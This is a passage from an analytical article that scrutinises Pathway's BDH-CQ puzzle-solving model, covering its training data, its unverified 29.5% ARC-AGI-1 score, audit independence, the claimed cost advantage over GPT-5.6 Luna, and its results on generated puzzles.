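θ has the same value in all four equations, before, during and after a puzzle. When Pathway says that the model learns from examples, it means that S changes. Some readers have found this unclear. A critique posted on 18 August 2026 beneath the paper by Engdahl and colleagues on the sharing site Hugging Face asks whether reading the demonstrations involves gradient updates, the small parameter adjustments used in training. The paper does answer this: θ "remains fixed" in equation 1, and no parameters change at inference.

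Other ARC systems do change their parameters. The one in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) uses test-time training, adjusting a language model's parameters to each puzzle before answering. This can help with kinds of reasoning missing from the training data, but every puzzle then needs its own short training run.

One reported check is consistent with the claim that BDH-CQ stays fixed. When the testers repeated the full evaluation with identical requests, all 419 outputs matched the earlier ones byte for byte. If the model had kept learning from the puzzles it had already answered, some outputs would probably have changed.

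### The training puzzles

If only the memory changes during use, the model must learn during training how to turn demonstrations into a usable memory. Engdahl and colleagues trained it on puzzles in the same format to predict an output grid after reading the preceding examples. Over many puzzles with different rules, the parameters can come to encode a general way of picking up rules. How well this works depends heavily on the variety of the puzzles.

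The starting point is the ARC-AGI-1 training set of 400 puzzles. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) reports that the set's makers built every example by hand over several months. The set is only 1.44 megabytes, typically with three to five examples per puzzle, which is very little data for training a neural network.

Two of the other public sets, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN100K, provide more examples of those same 400 rules. For RE-ARC, Hodel wrote a small program for each puzzle that generates new examples, and loosened any limits on grid size, colours or number of objects that the rule did not require (*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, 2024). For ARC-GEN100K, Moffitt also wrote a generator for each puzzle, but stayed close to the style of the originals and checked that the generators could reproduce every original example. The set contains 100,000 examples,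 about 250 per puzzle, which Moffitt first used to check entries in a programming contest.

ARC-GEN and RE-ARC differ substantially. Moffitt tested both sets with programs that another team had written to solve some of the original puzzles. The programs succeeded on all of the ARC-GEN examples but only 3.7% of the RE-ARC examples. A model trained on RE-ARC has less opportunity to rely on accidental features of the original grids, such as a fixed size.

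The remaining public sets add new rules. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with several variations on each. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains that they deliberately made the puzzles easy for people. Engdahl and colleagues also test BDH-CQ on ConceptARC, which complicates the results of that test. Li, Hu, Larsen and colleagues describe ARC-Heavy in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). People wrote programs that generate puzzles, and a language model produced variations on those programs, which can yield far more puzzles than making them by hand. The quality is less certain, because nearly a third of the original hand-written programs produce incorrect results, according to Moffitt.

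Pathway added privately curated puzzles and augmentations, which are copies altered to increase variety, to the training data. ARC researchers commonly rotate grids or swap colours, but Engdahl and colleagues do not list the alterations they used. They state that the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles were not used in training.

### From the network's output to two submitted answers

The four equations describe the network. The system that scored 29.5% also includes "input transformations, candidate construction, ranking, and the inference pipeline", and the paper has no further description of how these parts work.

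If you mirror every grid in the two-panel puzzle from left to right, the rule still holds and the correct answer is mirrored too. A system can therefore solve several altered versions of a puzzle, undo the alteration in each answer, and compare the results. An answer that recurs is more likely to be right. Engdahl and colleagues note that two rival solvers, HRM and TRM, vote this way, but do not disclose whether BDH-CQ does.

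In one recorded run on ConceptARC, the system submitted only one candidate for 75 of the 480 test inputs, and all 75 were correct. Something in the pipeline apparently detects when an answer is likely to be correct. Either agreement among answers to several altered versions of a puzzle or a good confidence score from running the model once would produce this pattern.

Two ConceptARC runs used identical grids but different puzzle labels and groupings of requests. The total score barely changed between the runs. The first candidate matched in 442 of 480 cases, but the full ranked list matched in only 276. Engdahl and colleagues suggest the request context, the time of the call or "an internal search path" as possible causes.

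On the public ARC-AGI-1 set, BDH-CQ submitted at least one correct answer for 130 of the 419 test inputs, and it ranked the correct answer first in 108 of those cases, or 83%. Its ranking is therefore fairly good at ordering the two answers it submits, but nobody outside Pathway can tell how many candidates it chose them from. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes a system that generates about 180 candidates per task and scores them by a symmetry-based measure, which its developers adopted after finding that the model's most likely output was insufficient. Much of BDH-CQ's accuracy could come from selection if it compares candidates on anything like that scale, but nearly all of it comes from the network if it compares only two or three grids.

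### What Pathway withholds

The Hugging Face critique lists many of the missing details and rates the paper's reproducibility at one star out of five. Those missing details and the gaps in the pipeline leave several basic questions unanswered.

| Undisclosed | What outsiders therefore cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the memory and the workspace | how much the memory can hold before demonstrations interfere |
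| Exact update rules and implementation | whether the memory adds or corrects, and how much of the 2025 design remains |
| Number of refinement steps | how much of the computation is latent reasoning |
| Private puzzles, augmentations and the proportions of the mixture | how closely the training puzzles resemble the evaluation puzzles |
| Training length, settings and total computing power | how much of the score comes from the training and how much from the design |
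| Input transformations, number of candidates and ranking method | how often the network finds the answer without help |

The AWS article adds that Pathway trained the model on Amazon machines with Nvidia H200 processors, but doesn't state how many it used or for how long. The effort settings don't help much with the last row either, because Engdahl and colleagues don't explain whether the lowest setting, MIN, reduces the refinement steps, the candidates or both.

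The four equations don't fill these gaps, because they specify only the inputs and outputs of each stage, and many designs would fit them. For example, a Transformer that condensed the demonstrations into a fixed-size state and then ran the same layers repeatedly on the query would satisfy all four. The paper doesn't include tests that remove parts of BDH-CQ one at a time and report the scores, which Pathway would need to find out which parts matter.

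The most useful figure for judging the ranking stage would be the score from a single run on each unaltered puzzle, with no selection afterwards. BDH-CQ solved 97 puzzles with its first answer, but the ranking had already chosen which answer came first, so 97 is not that score.

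## The score on ARC-AGI-1 and who checked it

Pathway ran BDH-CQ on all 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. A puzzle counts as solved only if the system gets every test input in it right, with two tries at each. Engdahl and colleagues report these totals:

| | First answer only | Either of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, out of 400 | 97 (24.25%) | 118 (29.5%) |
| Test inputs solved, out of 419 | 108 (25.8%) | 130 (31.0%) |

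The headline score is 118 out of 400 puzzles, or 29.5%. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* reports 29.4%, which is probably a mistake, because no whole number of puzzles out of 400 gives that percentage (117 would be 29.25%).

The paper gives a 95% interval of 25.2% to 34.2% for the score. The interval treats the 400 puzzles as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, and gives the range of success rates on that pool consistent with solving 118. BDH-CQ returned identical grids when the testers repeated the run, so the uncertainty comes from which puzzles were in the set. The interval doesn't account for two other relevant factors, a harder set of puzzles and the choices Pathway made while developing its final model.

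### Public and hidden puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, keeps its evaluation puzzles in separate sets. The public set is on GitHub, with answers. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set, but sends it to commercial models through their APIs, under agreements that the providers retain no data. The set is called semi-private because ARC Prize accepts that some of its puzzles may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses to score its competition.

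According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the secrecy is needed because a test taker must not know what the test will be. A developer who can see the puzzles can build the solutions into the system, even without meaning to. If a team tries many designs and keeps whichever scores best on the same 400 puzzles, it will slowly fit its system to those puzzles, and part of the score will reflect the team's work on them.

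There is also evidence that the public puzzles are easier. In 2024 ARC Prize ran five systems on both the public and the semi-private set, and published the results in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*:

| System | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method (GPT-4o writes and refines many programs) | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of a 2020 ARC competition | 39% | 17% |
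| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Four of the five did worse on the hidden puzzles, and icecuber lost more than half its score. ARC Prize did not know why, but it listed possible causes: the sets were small, models had seen the public answers in training, methods were overfitted to the public examples, or the sets differed in difficulty because the public one was made first. The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds ARC solvers on top of language models, has since found that many of those models also do significantly worse on the semi-private sets. ARC Prize now expects public ARC-AGI-1 scores to be higher than semi-private ones, and considers the two in good agreement if they are within ten points of each other.

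Nobody has published BDH-CQ's score on the semi-private set. If its score fell by the same proportion as icecuber's, it would be about 13%. With Claude 3.5's proportional loss it would be about 20%, and with Greenblatt's it would stay at 29.5%. Five systems from 2024 are a poor basis for a forecast, but their losses vary so much that 29.5% is best read only as a score on the public set.

### The comparison mixes two sets

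Pathway compares BDH-CQ's 29.5% with 34.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, and its press release calls the difference a "modest accuracy gain". The two figures almost certainly come from different puzzles. Pathway took the comparison scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard, for which ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's individual result pages are labelled this way too. For example, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives that model's score as 89.0% on "ARC-AGI-1 Semi-Private".

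Pathway does disclose on its chart which set each score comes from. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* says that open circles mark the public set and filled circles the semi-private set, and that BDH-CQ's points are open. The press release and the introduction put the two percentages side by side, but their text doesn't mention the difference.

Luna's lead is therefore probably larger than 4.7 points. A proper comparison would require running Luna at low effort on the 400 public puzzles or BDH-CQ on the hidden ones. Running Luna would be easier, since it is a commercial product and the public puzzles are free to download, but the web text used to train a language model may include the answers to those puzzles.

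### Why there is no verified score

ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models tested between June and 20 November 2026, has no entry for BDH-CQ, and one would be unlikely under the current rules.

A company can get a commercial model onto the verified leaderboard if the model has a public, heavily used API. ARC Prize requires more than $10 million in gross monthly revenue, reasoning that a product with that many paying customers has to work on more than one benchmark. Alternatively, a developer can publish the full solution as open source, not just the weights, and package it as a notebook on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. ARC Prize then swaps in the hidden puzzles and runs the notebook, which has to finish within 12 hours. Pathway reports that BDH-CQ completes the whole public set in well under an hour on one processor, so the time limit would not be an obstacle.

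BDH-CQ meets neither set of conditions, because Pathway has not released the code or weights and offers no public API. ARC Prize also says it rarely verifies systems when that means sending its puzzles to an untrusted API. The score is unverified because Pathway chose to keep the system closed, a decision it could reverse by publishing the solution. The lack of verification is not evidence that the model failed a test.

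ARC Prize also runs a leaderboard for community submissions, but an entry there would add little, because developers report their own scores on the public puzzles and ARC Prize checks them only in extraordinary cases, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation doesn't object to people publishing public-set scores on their own, but it asks them to name the data they used, explain how they tested, and state that ARC Prize has not verified the result. Pathway names the data prominently but doesn't state in either the press release or the introduction that ARC Prize has not verified the score. A reader who sees "ARC Prize Foundation's public leaderboard" there could easily assume that BDH-CQ is on it.

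### Three people who reran the test

Three people who don't work for Pathway have confirmed the score. Remigiusz Kinas works at Bielik AI, a Polish language-model project, and Richard Zhong studies model evaluation at New York University. Engdahl and colleagues describe Kinas and Zhong's work as an "independent black-box audit", and say in the same sentence that both are co-authors of the paper. In its press release, Pathway introduces Zhong as an NYU researcher who reproduced the results, but doesn't mention that he is a co-author.

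The third is Łukasz Kaiser, whom the press release quotes as having "replicated their ARC-AGI-1 results" himself. Kaiser is very well qualified, but the release also lists him among Pathway's investors and advisers. Its only account of the replication is his one-sentence statement, with no protocol, date or score.

The paper cites a report by each auditor. Kinas's covers both ARC-AGI-1 and ConceptARC and has the protocol number BDH-ARC-BBX-001. Zhong's is titled *What kinds of ARC problems does BDH-CQ solve, and which does it fail?* Pathway's introduction describes the audit report as public and linked from the paper, but the paper's printed reference list gives no web address for either report, and searching for their titles does not find them. The readily available information about the audits therefore comes from the paper itself, which the auditors helped to write.

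The lack of independence is not much of a worry for the count itself. Grading an ARC grid takes no judgement, since each cell either matches or doesn't, and the correct answers are on GitHub. The auditors could only have got the number wrong by making a blunder or inventing results, and anyone Pathway later gave access to could expose that in an afternoon. The bigger problem is that all the reported checks of the 29.5% use the same public puzzles, so any flaw that comes from using those puzzles would affect every check.

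### What a black-box rerun can show

The audit, done without access to the model's weights, supports the claim that a running service correctly answers 118 of the 400 puzzles. The repeat runs show that it does so consistently. Without these checks, a company could publish the best of several runs, or a score from a version that nobody else ever sees.

But the auditors see only the service's outputs, so a service that had memorised some of the public answers, or looked them up, would pass this test just as well as one that worked them out. The audit also can't confirm the parameter count, the absence of updates during use, or the claim that the model reasons in a latent workspace, so readers have only Pathway's word for these.

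Outright lookup of the answers is hard to believe, because a company willing to cheat with a complete answer key would presumably have reported a score higher than 29.5%. Two subtler possibilities deserve more attention. The first is selection. Engdahl and colleagues do not explain how they chose the final version of the model. If they compared several versions on the public evaluation set and kept the best, some of its score would be due to luck.

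A rough calculation shows how much this kind of selection could raise the score. The paper compares two effort settings of the same model, which disagreed on 19 of the 400 puzzles. One setting solved 13 that the other missed, and the other solved 6 that the first missed. If a team has ten equally good versions, and any two of them disagree on about 19 puzzles, the best of the ten will beat the average by about five puzzles, or just over one percentage point. Versions from separate training runs would probably disagree more often. With 80 disagreements, the advantage would be about two and a half points. Selection could therefore raise the score somewhat, but it couldn't account for most of it.

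The second possibility is overlap between the training puzzles and the test puzzles, which could have a much larger effect.

### Were the test puzzles new to the model?

Engdahl and colleagues state that they did not train BDH-CQ on any demonstration pairs from the evaluation puzzles. The rival solvers HRM and TRM, by contrast, are normally trained on the demonstrations from the puzzles they will be tested on. ARC Prize (2025) analysed HRM and concluded that most of its performance came from memorising solutions to those specific puzzles. The investigators could find this out only by changing parts of the system and its training and measuring the effects, because grading HRM's answers would not have revealed it.

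If Pathway's statement is right, BDH-CQ cannot have scored the way HRM did. Nobody outside the company can check the statement, and even if it is literally true, near-copies of evaluation puzzles in the training data would still be a problem. The training mixture includes privately curated puzzles that no outsider has seen. If a few of them use the same rule as an evaluation puzzle, with different grids, the model has practiced a rule that is supposed to be new to it. This could happen unintentionally, since people who write ARC-style puzzles have often studied the public ones, and language models that generate such puzzles have often been trained on them.

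A result in the paper's appendix makes wholesale memorisation an unlikely explanation for BDH-CQ's 29.5% on the public evaluation set. The researchers generated 400 new puzzles, calibrated to resemble the public set in measurable properties, and the model solved 149 of them, or 37.2%. If it had owed most of its public score to remembered answers, it should have done much worse on the new puzzles. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the generated puzzles may be easier, and Engdahl and colleagues warn that the two sets are not directly comparable.

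### ConceptARC and the opaque labels

For ConceptARC, however, the overlap is documented. Pathway lists it among the training data and also reports that BDH-CQ solved 95 of its 160 puzzles, or 59.4%. A puzzle counts as solved only if the model solves all three of its test inputs.

The model's 59.4% on ConceptARC is about twice its 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but it isn't a success rate on unseen puzzles, because the model was trained to predict outputs from ConceptARC. The paper doesn't make clear whether that training included the test inputs as well as the demonstrations, but the demonstrations alone would be enough to compromise the test. A model that has already practised a rule may only need to recognise it, not infer it from the examples. ConceptARC's puzzles are also easier by design, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much the training helped.

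The results are still useful for the narrower purpose of finding the model's weaknesses. BDH-CQ missed 65 of the 160 puzzles, even though they came from its own training data.

Engdahl and colleagues tested for one kind of shortcut. In the first ConceptARC run, each request included a label indicating the puzzle's concept, and the testers sent puzzles in batches grouped by concept. In principle, the system could have used the label or the other puzzles in the batch as hints, without working out the rule from the grids. For the second run, the testers kept the grids the same but replaced the labels with meaningless codes and mixed the concepts within each batch.

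The score barely moved. BDH-CQ solved 96 puzzles in place of 95, and 374 of the 480 test inputs both times. Six inputs came out right only in the first run and six others only in the second. With so few changes, and an even split between them, the labels and batches together are unlikely to have been worth more than a point or two in either direction. (The rerun changed both at once, so a gain from one could in theory have hidden a loss from the other. There is no particular reason to suspect this.)

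The rerun does not address the training overlap. If the model has memorised a puzzle, it can recognise it from the grids, which were identical in both runs. Engdahl and colleagues concede that the rerun "does not make ConceptARC a fresh benchmark" and cannot exclude exposure through training or through the choice of model version.

They report no such rerun for the 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the concern would be different. Names such as 0520fde7 don't reveal the rule, but each identifies a single puzzle with a published answer, which a model could have memorized under that name. Resubmitting the puzzles under random names would have been an easy way to rule this out. According to the paper, task identifiers played no part in training, which makes this less of a concern if true.

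A better test than any of these would use puzzles written by someone outside Pathway and never shown to the company. Engdahl and colleagues mention that the audit included a hand-crafted set, which comes closer to this standard, but it came from a co-author. ARC Prize already has a semi-private set for this purpose.

### Next to people and to the strongest models

BDH-CQ's 29.5% is a low score by the standards of late 2026. ARC Prize lists ten model releases at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The earliest, Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026, two months before Pathway's announcement. Many smaller and cheaper models score between 84% and 95%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 22.7%, is the only listed model with a lower ARC-AGI-1 score than BDH-CQ.

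Luna scores far higher with more reasoning effort. Its 30 July version is listed at 90.7%, compared with the 34.2% at low effort that Pathway chose for its comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash reaches 84.0% even at its own low setting, according to ARC Prize, although it costs more per puzzle than BDH-CQ.

People do much better on these puzzles than BDH-CQ. The two testers in *ARC Prize 2025* scored 97% and 98% on the private set, but their scores are better evidence of what people can achieve than of how the average person does. The commonly quoted figure for a more ordinary sample is 77%, from a New York University study of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

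In August Pathway named ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, as a next step, but it published no score on it for BDH-CQ with the announcement. Models with weak scores on ARC-AGI-1 have tended to score much lower on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite drops from 53.5% to 10.3%, and Nemotron from 22.7% to 1.9%. If BDH-CQ followed the same pattern, its current version would solve only a few per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

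## How the figure of 11 times cheaper is calculated

The $0.0007 per puzzle for BDH-CQ is an estimate. Engdahl and colleagues measured how long the model occupied an Nvidia H200 chip, about 0.85 seconds per puzzle, and assumed that the chip costs $3 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, they took the $0.040 per puzzle listed on ARC Prize's leaderboard in July 2026 and adjusted it for a price cut that OpenAI made at the end of that month.

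```
BDH-CQ            0.85 s × $3 / 3,600 s = $0.0007
Luna, old price   $0.040                             ratio  0.040 / 0.0007 = 57
Luna, new price   $0.040 × 0.2          = $0.008     ratio  0.008 / 0.0007 = 11
```

OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). ARC Prize had not updated its figure by 6 August, so Engdahl and colleagues corrected it themselves. Pathway's web introduction gives only the ratio of 57, which was already out of date when the introduction appeared.

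The 80% price cut therefore reduced the ratio to a fifth of its previous value, although neither model's performance on puzzles had changed. OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency. Its announcement quantifies two savings, a 20% reduction in serving costs and a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency. Even if these compound, they lower the cost by only about 30%. The rest of the cut must come from savings that OpenAI doesn't quantify or from a lower profit margin.

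Luna also solves more puzzles, so the cost per correct answer is a fairer unit. For BDH-CQ that is $0.0007 divided by 0.295, or about $0.0024. For Luna it is $0.008 divided by 0.342, or about $0.023, which makes the ratio just under 10. But a BDH-CQ user can't spend the savings on getting more correct answers, because identical requests return identical grids and a second run on the 282 failed puzzles would fail again. Luna can solve about 90% of the puzzles if the user pays for more effort.

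### A cost on one side, a price on the other

BDH-CQ's figure is the cost of the time a chip spends working. Luna's is a retail price, which has to cover idle chips, staff, profit, and a model that can also write code and draft letters. Pathway acknowledges the mismatch in its press release, saying the comparison costs "may reflect API pricing for generalist models".

A few invented but plausible assumptions show how much this matters. Each row changes only what its first column describes.

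| Assumption | BDH-CQ per puzzle | Luna per puzzle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.0007 | $0.008 | 11 |
| H200 at $2 an hour | $0.0005 | $0.008 | 17 |
| H200 at $6 an hour | $0.0014 | $0.008 | 6 |
| Luna costs OpenAI half its price | $0.0007 | $0.004 | 6 |
| Pathway's chip is busy a quarter of the time | $0.0028 | $0.008 | 3 |
| The same, and Pathway charges twice its cost | $0.0057 | $0.008 | 1.4 |

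The row about the busy chip deserves the most attention, because a new service with few customers leaves its machines idle for much of the day. But BDH-CQ may not need such an expensive chip, because its 150 million parameters take up only 300 megabytes at two bytes each, and an H200 has well over 100 gigabytes of memory. The published figure also leaves a lot of room for error. At 0.85 seconds of work per puzzle, an H200 would have to cost $34 an hour for BDH-CQ to cost as much as Luna.

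The costs on the leaderboard are not exact either. *Modality-Driven Search*, a system for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, cost $19.69 per puzzle when its developers ran it and $38.99 when ARC Prize did. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) suggests that failed and repeated API calls caused the difference. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to the underlying model succeeded.

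Some coverage treated the ratio as news about AI in general. In *Pathway breakthrough challenges AI economics*, Hiner wrote that Luna offers slightly better performance "at an astronomically more expensive price". Luna costs 0.8 cents per puzzle, or $3.20 for all 400, compared with 28 cents for all 400 with BDH-CQ.

The ratio also doesn't show where the saving comes from. The newsletter *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* attributes it to the absence of written reasoning. Generating fewer tokens surely accounts for part of it, but BDH-CQ is also very small and does only one kind of task. In their Hugging Face critique of the paper, Engdahl and colleagues ask for the obvious control, a Transformer with 150 million parameters under the same protocol, which Pathway has not published.

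### Training is not in the figure

Pathway does not disclose what it spent on training BDH-CQ, and none of that spending is in the $0.0007. This is normal for the leaderboard, whose figures for language models leave out training too. (The leaderboard does charge for training that happens on the test puzzles themselves, which is part of why the small recursive solvers HRM and TRM cost more than a dollar per puzzle.)

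Leaving out the cost of training matters more for a specialist model, because it has fewer uses to spread that cost over. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that training cost $1,000. Spread over the 400 evaluation puzzles, that adds $2.50 to each. Spread over a million puzzles, it adds a tenth of a cent, which is still more than the $0.0007 for running the model. Compared with using Luna, the owner would save $0.0073 per puzzle and recover the $1,000 after about 137,000 puzzles, but few people have that many coloured-grid puzzles to solve. Luna's training must have cost far more, but its customers also use it for many other tasks, and the price they pay presumably covers some of that cost.

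The independent developer mvakde raises a different objection to cost per puzzle in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Unlimited training beforehand can make the test puzzles familiar to a model, but the leaderboard's cost axis excludes the cost of that training. A low running cost may therefore partly reflect work that the model's developer paid for earlier.

### A second cost in the same paper

Engdahl and colleagues also compare two effort settings, STANDARD and MIN, on the full public set of 400 puzzles. STANDARD solved 118, which is the headline score, at a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle. MIN solved 111 at $0.00088 per puzzle. Both settings cost more than the advertised $0.0007.

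At $0.00265, BDH-CQ is about 3 times cheaper than Luna. At MIN's cost it is about 9 times cheaper.

The paper does not mention the conflict. At $3 an hour, $0.00265 corresponds to 3.2 seconds on an H200, nearly four times the 0.85 seconds in the main result. If the time was 0.85 seconds in both cases, the hourly rate must have been about $11. The $0.00265 could include overheads from the deployed service that the auditors queried, which a measurement of chip time leaves out. Pathway could also have made the system faster between the two measurements, or run it on different hardware. The two audit reports are the most likely place to find an explanation, but neither appears in searches.

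The $0.0007 figure comes with a stated time and hourly price, but the paper doesn't show how it derived the $0.00265 figure, which it gives as $0.00265246. Until Pathway reconciles the two, the paper supports at most a claim of "between 3 and 11 times cheaper", before any adjustment for the difference between a cost and a price.

### What more effort buys

In a separate experiment, Engdahl and colleagues varied the amount of latent reasoning during training so that they could run the model at three levels, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. They report the costs of LOW and MEDIUM as reductions from HIGH. The dollar figures below for those two levels come from applying the reductions to an assumed cost of $0.0007 for HIGH.

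| Setting | Score | Reported saving | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 29.5% | 0% | $0.00070 |
| MEDIUM | 27% | 11% | $0.00062 |
| LOW | 21% | 22% | $0.00055 |
| STANDARD | 29.5% | | $0.00265 |
| MIN | 27.75% | 67%, relative to STANDARD | $0.00088 |

Going from LOW to MEDIUM adds 24 solved puzzles, and going from MEDIUM to HIGH adds 10 more for the same extra cost. The total gain of 34 is too large to put down to chance, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the extra internal computation helps the model solve puzzles. The gain of 10 is less certain, because the paper doesn't report how many puzzles MEDIUM and HIGH each solved that the other missed. It also doesn't report a result with refinement switched off, which would show how well the model does without it.

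MIN and STANDARD don't fit on this scale. LOW saves 22% and loses 8.5 percentage points, while MIN saves 67% and loses only 1.75. (The smaller loss might be luck. The two settings disagreed on 19 puzzles, splitting 13 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in six.) The two pairs of settings probably control different things, because otherwise a small cut in computation would do far more damage than a large one. STANDARD may process three times as many altered copies of each puzzle as MIN, or three times as many candidate answers, but this is a guess based only on its costing almost exactly three times as much.

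Even at LOW, 78% of the cost remains. Part of it must come from reading the demonstrations, decoding grids and ranking candidates, and part from whatever refinement LOW still does.

For a model this small, 0.85 seconds is a long time. An H200 can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. One pass through 150 million parameters takes about 300 million operations per grid cell, if the model handles each cell separately and uses each weight once. At a tenth of its peak speed, the chip could complete about 280,000 of these passes in 0.85 seconds. A puzzle with seven grids of 15 by 15 cells has 1,575 cells, so the system could run the whole network over it about 180 times. BDH's weight sharing would lower that number. Either BDH-CQ does a lot of repeated work on each puzzle, or it leaves most of the chip unused and better engineering could make it even cheaper.

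Luna's effort settings cover a much wider range. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* describes Pathway's chart as showing Luna rising from 34.2% at low effort to about 56%, 77% and 88% at the next three levels. Scores typically level off as models reason for longer, according to the chart guide in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Luna's curve levels off near 90%, while BDH-CQ's is already flattening below 30%. Nobody has published a BDH-CQ result above HIGH, so a model trained for longer refinement might keep improving.

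### The frontier and its cheap end

A system is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. The cheapest system on a chart therefore always qualifies, however badly it scores. BDH-CQ's place on the frontier reflects more than its low cost, because it is also more accurate than the previous cheapest entry there, Qwen3 235B, an open-weight language model that scores 11.0% at $0.0025.

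| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ, headline cost | 29.5% | $0.0007 | $0.0024 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0% | $0.0025 | $0.023 |
| BDH-CQ, STANDARD cost | 29.5% | $0.00265 | $0.009 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Poetiq (GPT-OSS-b) | over 40% | under $0.01 | under $0.025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | 89.0% | $0.02 | $0.022 |
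| Two-stage harness on DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5% | $0.25 | $0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–98% | about $0.50–0.70 | about $0.50–0.70 |

The scores for BDH-CQ, Poetiq and the DeepSeek V3.2 harness come from the public puzzles, while those for Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from the semi-private ones.

The frontier claim holds despite the discrepancy in the paper, unlike the ratio of 11. Even if BDH-CQ costs $0.00265, no other system in the table reaches 29.5% for that price or less. BDH-CQ would no longer be cheaper than Qwen3 at that setting, but MIN still would.

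Pathway built its chart from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which has never included some cheap systems. One is Poetiq's harness, a program that calls a model repeatedly and checks its work. It runs on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Eight months before Luna's price cut, Poetiq told The Decoder that this system solved more than 40% of the public puzzles for less than a cent each (*The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). A harness can be inexpensive, although the one on DeepSeek V3.2 costs 25 cents.

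A small Transformer gets closer to BDH-CQ than any of these. mvakde trained it from scratch and ran it on the public set for 67 cents, and it scored 44%. That is $0.0017 for each of the 400 puzzles, including training, although the model trained on the demonstrations of the puzzles it then had to solve. BDH-CQ is less accurate than this model. It is cheaper at $0.0007 per puzzle but more expensive at $0.00265, and at the higher figure it would not be on any cost-accuracy frontier that included the Transformer.

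Luna at low effort is also a weak comparison. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at $0.02 per puzzle at maximum effort. That is about 28 times BDH-CQ's cost, but the model solves 89.0% of the puzzles, and its cost per solved puzzle is slightly lower than Luna's at low effort. Someone who needs most of the answers to be right would compare BDH-CQ with this DeepSeek model, and would probably choose the DeepSeek model despite its higher price per puzzle.

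Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the top of the chart, cost 700 to 1,000 times as much as BDH-CQ. TechRadar makes the same comparison. The two models solve about three times as many puzzles and can also do other work.

### Whether the claim still holds

Pathway's chart shows the leaderboard as it stood on 4 August 2026, and ARC Prize has added models since then. No result published up to early December shows another system reaching 29.5% for $0.0007 or less. Such a system may exist, but general language models will probably need a while longer to match that result. At Luna's current rates, $0.0007 buys 3,500 input tokens or fewer than 600 output tokens. The puzzle with seven grids of 15 by 15 cells takes about 3,100 tokens to write out, if each cell and each separator counts as one. Luna's customers would therefore spend nearly all of the $0.0007 on input, before the model produced any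 answer.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. If Luna's successors follow that trend and BDH-CQ's cost stays the same, the 11-fold advantage that Pathway announced in August 2026 will disappear in a little over 11 months, by the summer of 2027. A 3-fold advantage would last about five months. However, ARC-AGI-1 may not have been among the five benchmarks, and Pathway can also cut its own costs.

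## Which puzzles it solves and where it fails

BDH-CQ's overall score doesn't show which kinds of rule it can pick up from examples. To find out, Engdahl and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on newly generated puzzles with known answers. The model cannot have seen these exact puzzles in training, but it has probably seen the operations, because its training data includes ConceptARC, which covers extending to a boundary, copying and ordering. The tests therefore measure how well the model applies familiar kinds of operation to new grids.

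### Longer lines and more bars

Each of the first four experiments tests one operation at gradually increasing difficulty. Every puzzle has three demonstrations and two test inputs, and the demonstrations always use easy versions of the operation.

| Operation | Range in the demonstrations | Test outputs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a line from a seed cell to the edge | 1 to 3 cells | 48 of 48, at distances from 2 to 8 |
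| Copy a small pattern to every grey marker | 1 or 2 copies | 48 of 48, with 1 to 4 copies |
| List the colours of bars from shortest to tallest | 2 to 4 bars | nearly all up to 5 bars, then 29 of 36 at six, 8 of 24 at seven, 1 of 24 at eight |
| Recolour only the cells inside every nested frame | 1 to 3 frames | nearly all up to 4 frames, then 29 of 36 at five |

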